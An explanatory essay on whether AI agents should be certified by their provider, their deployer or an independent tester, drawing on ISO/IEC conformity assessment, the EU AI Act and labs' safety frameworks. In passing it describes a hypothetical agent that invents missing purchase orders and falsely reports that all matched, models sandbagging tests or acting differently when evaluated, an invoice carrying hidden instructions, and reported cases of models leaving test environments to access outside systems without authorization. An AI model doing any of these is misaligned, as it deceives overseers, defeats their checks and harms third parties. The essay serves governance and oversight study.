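# Who Should Certify the Behavior of AI Agents: the Provider, the Deployer or an Independent Tester

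## What is being certified, and by whom

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model plans a task and carries it out using other software, for example by searching databases, writing files, sending email or moving money. It often does this without a person approving each step. Companies use agents for customer service, recruitment, programming and accounting. Anyone who relies on an agent needs a reason to believe it behaves as intended. The company that makes the agent can provide one, the organization that uses it can check for itself, or an outside body can examine the agent and issue a certificate.

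Makers and buyers of ordinary goods have long shared a vocabulary for this choice. The general term is conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. *Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), gives the standard definitions. Its core terms go back to guidance on certifying manufactured goods. The "object" of an assessment can be a product, a service, a system, a claim, a person or an organization. A specified requirement is any need or expectation that someone has stated, in general terms or in detail. An assessment can also demonstrate that the object does not meet the requirements.

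### A hospital group and its invoices

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads the amount and bank details on each invoice and looks for a matching purchase order. If it finds one and the amount is below €10,000, it releases the payment. Otherwise it passes the invoice to a clerk. A software firm built the agent and sells it to many customers. The underlying model comes from a frontier lab, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models, and the firm pays the lab for access.

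The case is invented but ordinary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into nine common categories. Its finance agent does much the same work and connects to accounting software, banking systems, document stores and email.

In this arrangement, the lab is the model developer, the software firm is the agent builder, and the hospital group is the deployer, meaning the organization that uses the agent in its own operations. "Provider" means the supplier of whatever is being assessed, so the lab is the provider of the model and the software firm is the provider of the agent.

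### From selection to surveillance

*Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft ISO/IEC guide for people who design assessment schemes, divides an assessment into a series of functions. Suppose someone wants to show that the invoice agent releases no payment without a matching purchase order.

The assessor begins with selection, deciding which version of the agent to examine, with which settings and on which invoices. Few objects can be examined completely, so selection usually includes drawing a sample.

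The next step is determination, the gathering of facts. Testing establishes one or more characteristics of the object by a set procedure, such as feeding the agent 2,000 invoices, some without orders, and recording what it pays. In an audit, the auditor gathers relevant information, such as the agent's payment logs and the software firm's records of past faults, and weighs it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand. ISO/IEC also distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. An assessor can verify that the agent made no payment without a matching order last quarter, but can only validate the claim that it will make none next quarter.

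A reviewer then considers whether the evidence is suitable and sufficient, and someone decides whether it demonstrates that the object fulfils the requirements. If it does, the assessor issues a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, a mark or an entry in a public list. This step, called attestation, involves the largest inference in the assessment. As ISO/IEC explains in the draft guide, a test result pertains only to the items tested, whereas the statement of conformity can cover the entire object. A certificate can therefore cover an agent as a whole even though the test result applies only to 2,000 invoices. The statement of conformity does not by itself create a contractual or legal guarantee.

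Some statements expire on a set date, while others stay valid through surveillance, the systematic repetition of assessment activities after the statement is issued. Objects that change significantly over time and services that run continuously need surveillance. An invoice agent fits both descriptions, since the lab may update the model and the agent handles payments continuously. The checks can be repeated at intervals or run constantly through automated monitoring.

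### First, second and third parties

Who does this work is a separate matter from what the work consists of. ISO/IEC classifies assessors by their relation to the object:

- First-party assessment is the work of the organization that provides the object. If the software firm hires a consultant and controls what the consultant does, the assessment is still first-party.
- Second-party assessment is the work of someone with a user's interest in the object, usually the buyer. The category also takes in consumer groups and regulators that protect consumers and the public, because they represent users' interests. A government examiner of AI agents would therefore normally count as a second party, however independent of the industry.
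- Third-party assessment is the work of a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

Independence here means freedom from another organization's control, and impartiality means freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. An assessor can have one without the other.

The name for an attestation depends on who makes it. A first party attesting to its own product issues a declaration, or self-declaration. A third party's attestation is a certification. A second party's has no name, perhaps because a satisfied buyer can just buy the product. Strictly speaking, then, only an independent body can certify an AI agent. In everyday usage, people also speak of a company certifying its own product, and the real disagreement is over whose statement everyone else should accept.

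Different parties can do the testing, auditing and attestation within the same assessment. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, stress that a test produces evidence but does not include attestation. A software firm can declare conformity based on an outside laboratory's report, and a certifier can use tests from the firm's own laboratory.

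Certification arrangements differ widely even among ordinary products. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/35/EU* (2014), the manufacturer of a kettle sold in the European Union declares "on his sole responsibility" that the kettle meets the legal requirements. For nearly all children's toys in the United States, an outside laboratory runs the tests and the manufacturer or importer then issues the certificate, according to *Third Party Testing*, guidance from the federal consumer safety regulator, CPSC. That certificate is a declaration in ISO/IEC's terms, because the supplier signs it. A pacemaker cannot go on sale in the European Union until a notified body, an outside assessor designated by an EU country, has examined its design and its maker's quality system.

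According to Carnahan and Phelps, people usually rely on a declaration when a faulty product would have minor consequences, its seller would face suitable penalties, or there is a way to take it off the market. It is debatable whether an agent that moves a hospital's money meets any of these conditions.

An assessor's competence also needs checking. Accreditation is a formal finding by a higher body that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of assessment. It is a third-party attestation about the assessor, not the product. If an accreditation body finds a laboratory fit to test payment software, the hospital group learns nothing directly about the invoice agent. The chain of checks ends with the accreditation bodies, which attest to their own conformity, as Carnahan and Phelps point out. In Europe they also assess one another, according to an overview by Portail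 Qualité (2024), the Luxembourg government's quality portal.

### Model, agent and deployment

"The AI" in the hospital's accounts department is three separate things, and a certificate for one does not apply to the others.

The model is the trained system that the lab supplies to many customers for many purposes. It turns text and other input into output and cannot access a bank account until someone gives it access. The agent is the model together with tools, instructions and permissions. The software firm instructed the agent to match every invoice with an order and allowed it to read supplier records but not alter them. The deployment is the agent at work in one organization, with that organization's data, connected accounts, payment limits and staff. The hospital group set the €10,000 limit, loaded its list of suppliers and assigned the clerks who handle exceptions.

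The model, the agent and its deployment can each fail while the others are sound. A well-behaved model can do damage in an agent with permission to change suppliers' bank details. A sound agent can pay the wrong company if its supplier list is outdated, and the clerks who are supposed to catch errors may approve everything they are shown. Carnahan and Phelps point out that a standard for a coffee pot's cord alone cannot establish that the pot is electrically safe, since the heating element may be faulty. Similarly, a test of the model alone cannot establish that the agent or its deployment is safe.

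European law makes a similar distinction. According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's AI Act regulates an agent built on another company's general-purpose model as two objects, the model and the system, with separate duties for the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer. The Act does not define "agent", and how it treats one depends on what the agent is used for. An agent that screens job applicants must undergo a conformity assessment. Nannini and colleagues classify a finance agent as high-risk if it judges creditworthiness. The hospital's agent only matches and pays invoices, so on that reading the Act does not require a conformity assessment, and a certificate would be voluntary.

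A certificate can also cover a company rather than its products. ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable standard for AI management systems, covers how an organization runs its AI work. A software firm that holds this certificate has shown an auditor its policies and procedures, but the auditor may never have looked at the invoice agent.

With the objects apart, the parties fall into place, and the same company turns out to hold different positions.

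| Object | Frontier lab | Software firm | Hospital group | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | First party | Second party | Second party | Third party |
| Agent | Component supplier | First party | Second party | Third party |
| Deployment | Component supplier | Component supplier | First party | Third party |

The software firm is a first party for the agent, which it supplies, and a second party for the model, which it uses. It acts as a buyer with a strong incentive to find faults when it compares several labs' models before choosing one, but as a seller when it tests its own agent, even with the same staff and perhaps the same invoices. The hospital group also has two roles. It uses the agent, but it set up its own deployment, so a check by its finance department on its own payment limits is a self-assessment.

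Component suppliers, such as the lab, fit the scheme badly. The lab does not sell the agent, use it or answer to the software firm, so it could count as a third party under a literal reading of ISO/IEC's definition, even though it earns money each time the agent runs. Portail Qualité has a stricter definition, which requires a third party to have no user interest "or other commercial interest" in the object. That definition excludes the lab, which seems the better result.

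The table does not include patients or suppliers. A supplier loses money if the agent pays a fraudster instead, and a patient may wait for treatment if an unpaid distributor stops delivering a drug. Neither provides or uses the model, the agent or the deployment, so neither is a party to any of these assessments. At most, a regulator that acts for the public represents them. Whoever assesses the agent chooses the requirements, and so decides whether harm to patients and suppliers counts.

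### Capability, reliability, safeguards and alignment

A statement of conformity must also support a claim, and people make at least four kinds of claims about how an AI system behaves.

A capability claim is about what a system can do at its best, for example that an agent can read a scanned invoice in Portuguese or that a model cannot write working code for a cyberattack. One clear success is enough to show that a system can do something. Showing that it cannot is harder, because a failed attempt may only mean that the tester asked in the wrong way.

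Reliability is how often the system does its job correctly under normal conditions. Ordinary product testing works well for measuring it. If an assessor draws *n* invoices at random from the hospital's real workload and the agent handles all of them correctly, the true error rate *p* is below roughly 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. (The bound comes from solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.) So if the agent handles 3,000 invoices without an error, the assessor can claim an error rate below roughly one in a thousand at that confidence level, provided that future invoices resemble past ones.

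Claims about safeguards against misuse concern how well the system resists people who try to use it for harm. For example, a fraudster might hide text in an invoice that instructs the agent to treat the invoice as already approved. An assessor can hire skilled attackers and count how often they succeed, but if none do, that shows only that these attackers failed with the methods they tried.

Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues the aims its developers and users intend, including when it is unobserved or obstructed. Suppose an agent matches invoices to purchase orders before paying them, and the purchase-order database goes down on a day when 300 invoices are due. An aligned agent stops and tells a clerk, while a misaligned one might make up the missing orders, pay all 300 invoices and report that they all matched.

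This is the hardest of the four claims to test, partly because an assessor cannot draw a random sample of unobserved moments when every test is an observation. The 3/*n* rule works for reliability because the assessor can draw invoices at random from the work the claim is about. If the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, it may behave differently in the test and at work. In that case, 3,000 clean trials are evidence only of how the model behaves when tested, and running another 30,000 would not change that.

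Routine work reveals little about an agent's aims. An agent that pursues correct payment and an agent that pursues a good score from its reviewers will both pay an ordinary invoice correctly. They behave differently only when the two aims call for different actions, as they do when the database is down. The assessor has to think of such situations in advance and stage them convincingly. The assessor also needs to know what the developers and users intended, which may not be written down anywhere. Everyone would agree that a payment to the wrong account is an error, but the software firm and the hospital group might disagree about whether the agent should have paid an urgent drug supplier without an order, against its instructions.

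This difficulty also affects the other claims. A model that deliberately underperforms in a capability test will look safer than it is, and a model that takes more care when it detects an assessor will look more reliable than it is. Evidence for capability limits, reliability and safeguards therefore depends on the assumption that the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment, which is itself a claim about alignment.

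## The case for the provider certifying its own agents

If the invoice agent does make up purchase orders on the day its database goes down, employees of the two companies that made it are best placed to work out why. The lab's engineers know what they trained the model on and which answers the training rewarded. The software firm's engineers wrote the agent's instructions and chose its tools.

Providers have a case for certifying their own products because they know how the model was trained. This case is especially strong for alignment. No one can tell from routine invoices whether the model learned to pay the right people or to please its reviewers, but the lab can check its training records. If the scoring rule gave full marks to any report ending in "all matched", the engineers have reason to suspect that the model learned to please its reviewers. They can also check whether the training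 data included the test invoices, since a good score means little if it did.

Some of the evidence relevant to certifying an agent exists only inside the company that built its model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its published policy on severe risks from its models, covers the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research. To judge how close its models are to that point, Google may look at how much they have sped up its own research, as well as test scores. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers measure dangerous capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals can hide what the model can do. OpenAI may have to build that version specially, and an outside laboratory can test it only if OpenAI provides it.

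A provider can also test early and often. Google assesses checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages, both before and after release. If a model starts covering up errors between two checkpoints, the engineers know roughly which stretch of training to examine. An examiner who receives only the finished model cannot make this comparison.

The provider can also repair the defects it finds. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) gives a small demonstration, using software that reads emotions from faces for an art installation whose film changes with the viewer's expression. The researchers had earlier assessed the original software against a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organization. Nobody was developing that software any more, so they could list its defects but not fix them. For the 2026 study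 they rebuilt it, which put them in a provider's position. Their first assessment showed that the data contained too little information about race and age to test for fairness. They adapted the datasets, improved the model and assessed it again, and this time it met the criteria with higher accuracy.

However, the same team chose what to examine, fixed the system and decided that it passed. The team covered reliability and fairness but left out the catalogue's other four dimensions, partly for lack of time. The study is decent evidence that self-assessment improves a product, but it gives outsiders little reason to rely on the result.

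Self-certification also avoids adding to the risk of theft. An outside examiner checking a model's alignment would want access to training data, internal logs and perhaps the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), and each additional login creates another opportunity for theft. The provider's own staff already have this access.

Self-certification also keeps responsibility with one party, as when the European kettle maker declares conformity on his sole responsibility. If an outside body had certified the invoice agent and the agent then paid a fraudster, the software firm could cite the certificate in its defense, and the certifier could blame gaps in the firm's documents.

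This last argument is weaker than it looks, because under the EU's AI Act the provider of a high-risk system signs the declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for compliance even when an outside body has examined the system. Responsibility is also already divided whenever the lab and the agent builder are different companies. Nannini and colleagues describe the agent provider's basic task as a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The agent builder can draw up that inventory but cannot vouch for how a separate lab trained the model. The argument from knowledge is therefore strongest for a frontier lab that sells an agent built on its own model.

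### How a lab certifies itself

Frontier labs' procedure has the same parts as conformity assessment, though the labs seldom use that vocabulary. A published safety framework serves as the specified requirements. Staff run evaluations, which are the determination step. They report the results in a system card, which accompanies a new model and describes its tests and known risks, or in a broader risk report. Executives then decide whether to release the model.

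OpenAI runs automated tests on every model covered by its Preparedness Framework before release, and staff compile the results in a report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reads the report and can ask for deeper study. One threshold it checks is whether the model could give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. If a model crosses a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The group makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May 2026 to cover legal duties in California and the EU, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

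Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. In-house experts draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final determination. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. These checks give many people who know the work a chance to catch a false claim in the report.

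All three companies keep discretion over outside testing. Anthropic has external parties run evaluations "as appropriate". OpenAI works with third parties "when available and feasible", and only if it has decided that a release warrants deeper testing. Google involves outsiders "where required or appropriate". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's framework, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

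Anthropic has gone further than "as appropriate" in one respect. It must obtain an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and when the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. A highly capable model is one that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, and its officers, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within its governance structure, decide whether the omissions are that serious. The trust has also been able to request a review since April 2026, according to the policy's changelog (Anthropic, 2026).

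A company that sets its own requirements can also change them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that approach with two lists, one of things it plans to do whatever its competitors do and one of recommendations for the whole industry. It reasoned that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people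 had relied on when making important decisions.

In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of the ways it had fallen short of its own policy in the first year. One round of evaluations was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six. It had a sensible reason, since rushing makes tests worse, but the same company missed the deadline, assessed the harm and extended the deadline.

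Anthropic writes in its 2026 policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties, rather than developers, to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which of those arguments are adequate.

### Internal control under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes self-assessment the normal route for stand-alone high-risk systems, meaning those that are not part of a regulated product such as a medical device. These systems can count as high-risk in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Under Article 43, providers in every area except biometrics follow the internal control procedure in Annex VI, which involves no outside body. The provider of an agent that ranks job applicants, for example, does its own assessment. The duties take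 effect in December 2027.

Under internal control, the provider makes three checks. First, it verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products, meets the Act's requirements. Second, it examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the rules on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. Third, it checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. It then signs the declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and keeps the paperwork for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

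Under the alternative, Annex VII, a notified body does much of this work. It approves the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It can look at the training and test data, demand further tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. If it has tried everything else and still can't tell whether the system conforms, it can obtain access to the trained model. It issues a certificate and carries out periodic audits.

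Only providers of biometric systems face this route, and even they can choose internal control if they have fully applied either certain European Commission specifications or the harmonized standards, which are European technical standards that give a product the legal presumption of conformity. The Act classes emotion recognition with biometrics, and the harmonized standards were still incomplete when Autischer and colleagues carried out their project. A company selling their emotion recognition system under the Act would therefore need a notified body until the standards or specifications were available, however good its own assessment.

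According to the Act's recitals, legislators kept outside assessment narrow, at least at first, because existing certifiers' experience was in product safety, where the risks are different. That reason has little to do with trust in providers. The Commission can later extend Annex VII to the other seven areas.

Article 43 does not apply to the general-purpose model underneath an agent. Providers of the most powerful models have a separate duty to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses.

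### Common practice elsewhere

Europe is typical in relying on providers and users to check themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of the EU and nineteen other places that host no frontier developer, including Britain, Japan, India and Brazil. It found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI in laws, guidance, strategies and bills. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty for assessment by an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because they offer a choice.

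These figures are evidence of what governments accept but a weak guide to what works. Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, apply to the company that built the model. The survey also leaves out the United States and China, where developers build most of the strongest models. Its most useful finding for this question may be that the great majority of provisions specify a type of test but not the result needed to pass. An organization that assesses itself under such a provision therefore also sets its own pass mark.

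In the United States, the nearest thing to a national policy on the question is an agreement without legal force. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

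1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and companies make sure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

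The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it does not rule out later laws. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

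Three of the four layers are inside the company. The third layer uses an outside auditor, and press accounts differ on what that auditor should examine. Mascellino reports that the auditor assesses the controls. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, the auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. An auditor who assessed only the controls could confirm that the software firm reviews every alert about its invoice agent without learning whether the agent invents purchase orders when no alert goes off.

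### Incidents during the companies' own tests

The accord's wording about hacking followed a series of disclosures that tested the argument for self-certification. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

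The disclosures partly support the provider's case. The behavior appeared in the companies' own tests, and a laboratory that examined only the released product would have had no logs of it. The companies also control the test environments, so they can close the route the models took, while an outsider could only recommend closing it.

Outside testers can also observe such behavior, however. Schwab and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

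The difficulties come after detection. The owners of the systems that Claude entered had no part in the tests. Unless they noticed the intrusion themselves, they depended on Anthropic to find it, decide that it mattered and tell them. Outsiders also cannot tell from the four reported cases how many the company missed, because the public list would look much the same whether Anthropic had caught nearly all of them or only a tenth.

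What a company knows about its models may also fail to affect its decision to release them. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, OpenAI had the superior knowledge that defenders of self-certification describe, but its executives did not act on it.

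Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public, also described by Basu, warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is candid, and it may also protect the company if investors later sue. But a hospital group can't use it to judge whether a particular model is fit to pay invoices.

A procedure built around the release decision also doesn't cover the damage a model can do in testing, before anyone decides to release it. Google's framework requires measures against misuse only before external deployment, and measures against misalignment before external or high-risk internal deployment, but it requires neither for further development.

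### Liability and reputation

Defenders of self-certification reply that providers can lose a lot of money if their agents cause harm. If a court will make a company pay for the harm it causes, the company gains by spending on prevention until another euro of precautions saves less than a euro of expected damages. It has reason to do this without a certifier, and it knows better than a certifier which precautions are cheap.

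This argument is fairly persuasive for the invoice agent. A wrong payment has a date, an amount and a recipient. The hospital group can claim the money back under its contract, unless the contract caps the software firm's liability, and it can switch suppliers. A patient who waits for a drug because the agent failed to pay the distributor is in a worse position. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which Nannini and colleagues list among the laws that agent providers face, allows injured people to claim for defective software. But the patient would still have to show that the delay caused an injury and trace the delay back through the distributor and the hospital to the agent.

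The argument is weaker still for very large harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. If a company owns assets worth *A* and its product has a probability *p* of causing harm worth *H*, its expected loss is *pH* when *H* is less than *A*, but only *pA* when *H* is greater. The company therefore has no financial reason to prevent the part of the harm that exceeds *A*. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the time of the accord, the company was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so on paper it could cover the damages, but much of that valuation would probably vanish in the same disaster.

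A provider's reputation can suffer without a court case, and there are signs that this risk has some effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could make confident safety decisions. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. But a provider's reputation suffers only from problems that become known. Anthropic attracted attention for its four cases after reporting them, while a competitor that never looked for such cases would have had none to report.

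Competition also weakens the discipline. Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, though it promises to stay more protective than that rival. Google's framework has it consider other companies' weak protections when deciding how much risk its own release would add. A careless competitor can therefore lower the standard a careful provider certifies itself against.

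## The case for the deployer testing what it uses

The hospital group has little reason to approve an agent that doesn't work, because it loses its own money when the invoice agent pays a fraudster and earns nothing when the software firm sells the agent to someone else. Its accounts staff also know things about the job that the lab and the software firm do not, such as which two suppliers have almost the same name, which distributor puts its credit notes on the second page, and which unpaid bills would hold up a delivery of drugs.

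The hospital group can also test the agent on a better sample of invoices. An error-free run is good evidence of reliability only if the invoices come from the work the agent will do. The software firm has to use other customers' invoices or invent some, while the hospital group can use its own from last year, for which it already knows the right answers. It can also run the agent alongside its clerks for a month and compare their decisions before it lets the agent pay anyone.

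Published benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for comparing models, are a poor substitute for the deployer's own testing. Ho, Martin and Tagal point out in *The Law of Evaluation* (2026) that benchmarks leave out users' behavior, deliberate attacks and changes in the data over time. A model may also have seen the questions during training.

Once the agent is in use, the hospital group decides which accounts it can access, keeps its logs and can switch it off. The logs are useful evidence about alignment because they record what the agent did during ordinary work, when there were fewer signs that it was being tested.

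### Models as insider risks

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive based a general argument on these powers in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He notes that engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular code but cannot trace a model's behavior to particular training data or weights. He concludes that a provider's assurances do not relieve the user of responsibility for what the model does. In his view, companies should treat a model like a powerful employee, who may mean no harm but can still make mistakes or be compromised.

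Companies already know how to manage such employees by limiting what each person can access, recording what they do and restricting the damage any one of them could cause. Nadella wants the same controls for models, placed outside the model so that it cannot alter them. In the hospital's case, the payment system would block any transfer above €10,000, however the agent justified it. Every action would be logged in a tamper-proof record that a person can read, so an investigator would not have to rely on the agent's account. An authorized person could stop the agent mid-task. Nannini and colleagues also place limits on an agent's permissions outside the model, and count this among the main cybersecurity problems for agents under EU law.

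Nadella explicitly sets aside the problem of alignment, and that approach works well for some agents. Suppose the payment system lets the agent pay out no more than €200,000 a day, and staff notice and stop any problem within three days. The hospital group can then lose at most €600,000 in wrong payments, whatever the model was trying to do. Establishing that limit requires testing the payment system and the staff, but not certifying the model's aims.

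But a limit on payments does not protect a distributor the agent fails to pay, or the patient waiting for that distributor's drugs. Limits are also harder to write for agents that do open-ended work, such as programming, because nobody can list every acceptable action in advance. The user also still depends on the provider for some of the evidence. Nadella calls it non-negotiable that models show their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before acting, but only the provider can make it visible. He also concedes that this reasoning may not accurately describe what the model is doing.

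Microsoft has a commercial interest here, since it sells security and access-control software to the companies that would need these controls, but the engineering argument doesn't depend on who supplies the controls.

### What regulators expect of users

The EU's AI Act gives deployers of high-risk systems their own duties. Suppose the hospital group also uses AI to rank emergency patients by urgency, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Under Article 26, the group must follow the provider's instructions and assign trained staff with the authority to oversee the system. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must also monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, suspend use and tell both the provider and the market surveillance authority, the public body that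 checks products already on sale.

Article 27 also requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system may affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must then send the results to the market surveillance authority.

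Article 27 makes the deployer consider people outside the organization, which a commercial buyer might not otherwise do. But neither article requires the deployer to test the system before using it. A hospital could meet both by following the manual, training its staff and writing a careful assessment, without comparing the system's rankings with those of its own doctors. Both articles take effect in December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. A deployer that substantially alters a high-risk system can also take on the provider's duties.

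American bank supervisors have longer experience with buyers checking suppliers' models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other federal bank regulators, replaces guidance from 2011. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as one that predicts which borrowers will default. The guidance acknowledges that a vendor may withhold the code, data or method, but says that the principles still apply. Sound practice is for the bank to have its own staff or an outside party validate the product.

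Validation has three parts:

- The validator examines the model's conceptual soundness, meaning its design, assumptions and choice of data. If the theory is hard to evaluate, comparing the model with others may be more practical.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened, for example predicted defaults with real ones.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

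The bank normally validates a model before first use. If it needs the model urgently, it can restrict its use or watch it more closely until validation is complete. The people who criticize the model need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get things changed. The Federal Reserve calls this "effective challenge". A software buyer's ordinary trial period seldom meets this standard.

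This guidance is a good template for AI agents, but it does not cover them. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to work out suitable controls under their general risk management. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. According to the consultancy KPMG, the agencies said they expected to issue a request for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones. One difficulty they face is that many of an agent's tasks have no clear result to test against, whereas a bank can check a credit model's predictions against which loans defaulted.

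US federal agencies have a more direct duty to test. Ho and colleagues describe instructions issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. Before deploying "high-impact" AI, an agency must test it in realistic conditions and write an impact assessment, which an independent reviewer inside the agency checks for gaps. The agency must then monitor the system for changes.

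### Users who checked their suppliers' claims

The best-known case of a user's test contradicting a supplier comes from hospitals. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, included a model in its software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical center.

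The Michigan researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

With the alert set at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model would have flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, only 12 percent of which involved sepsis. It would have missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 percent.

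Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Tuning the alert threshold would change the balance between false alarms and missed cases, but not the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. A better objection is that Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently, so their figures are not strictly comparable. That difference is a reason for a hospital to run its own test with the definition its doctors use.

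Epic later adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and recommended training the model on each hospital's own patient data before use (Ross, 2022, *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, in the health news outlet STAT). In effect, Epic accepted that a model can need local data to work well.

Another Michigan team retested the original model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). When the team counted only scores given before doctors ordered a blood culture, a sign that the doctors already suspected infection, the AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than chance. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from records of what the doctors were already doing. A tester who knew only the final diagnosis could have missed this.

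Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests frontier models on its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October 2026 round gave six models eleven tasks. Staff graded the output as they would a human colleague's, and only a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

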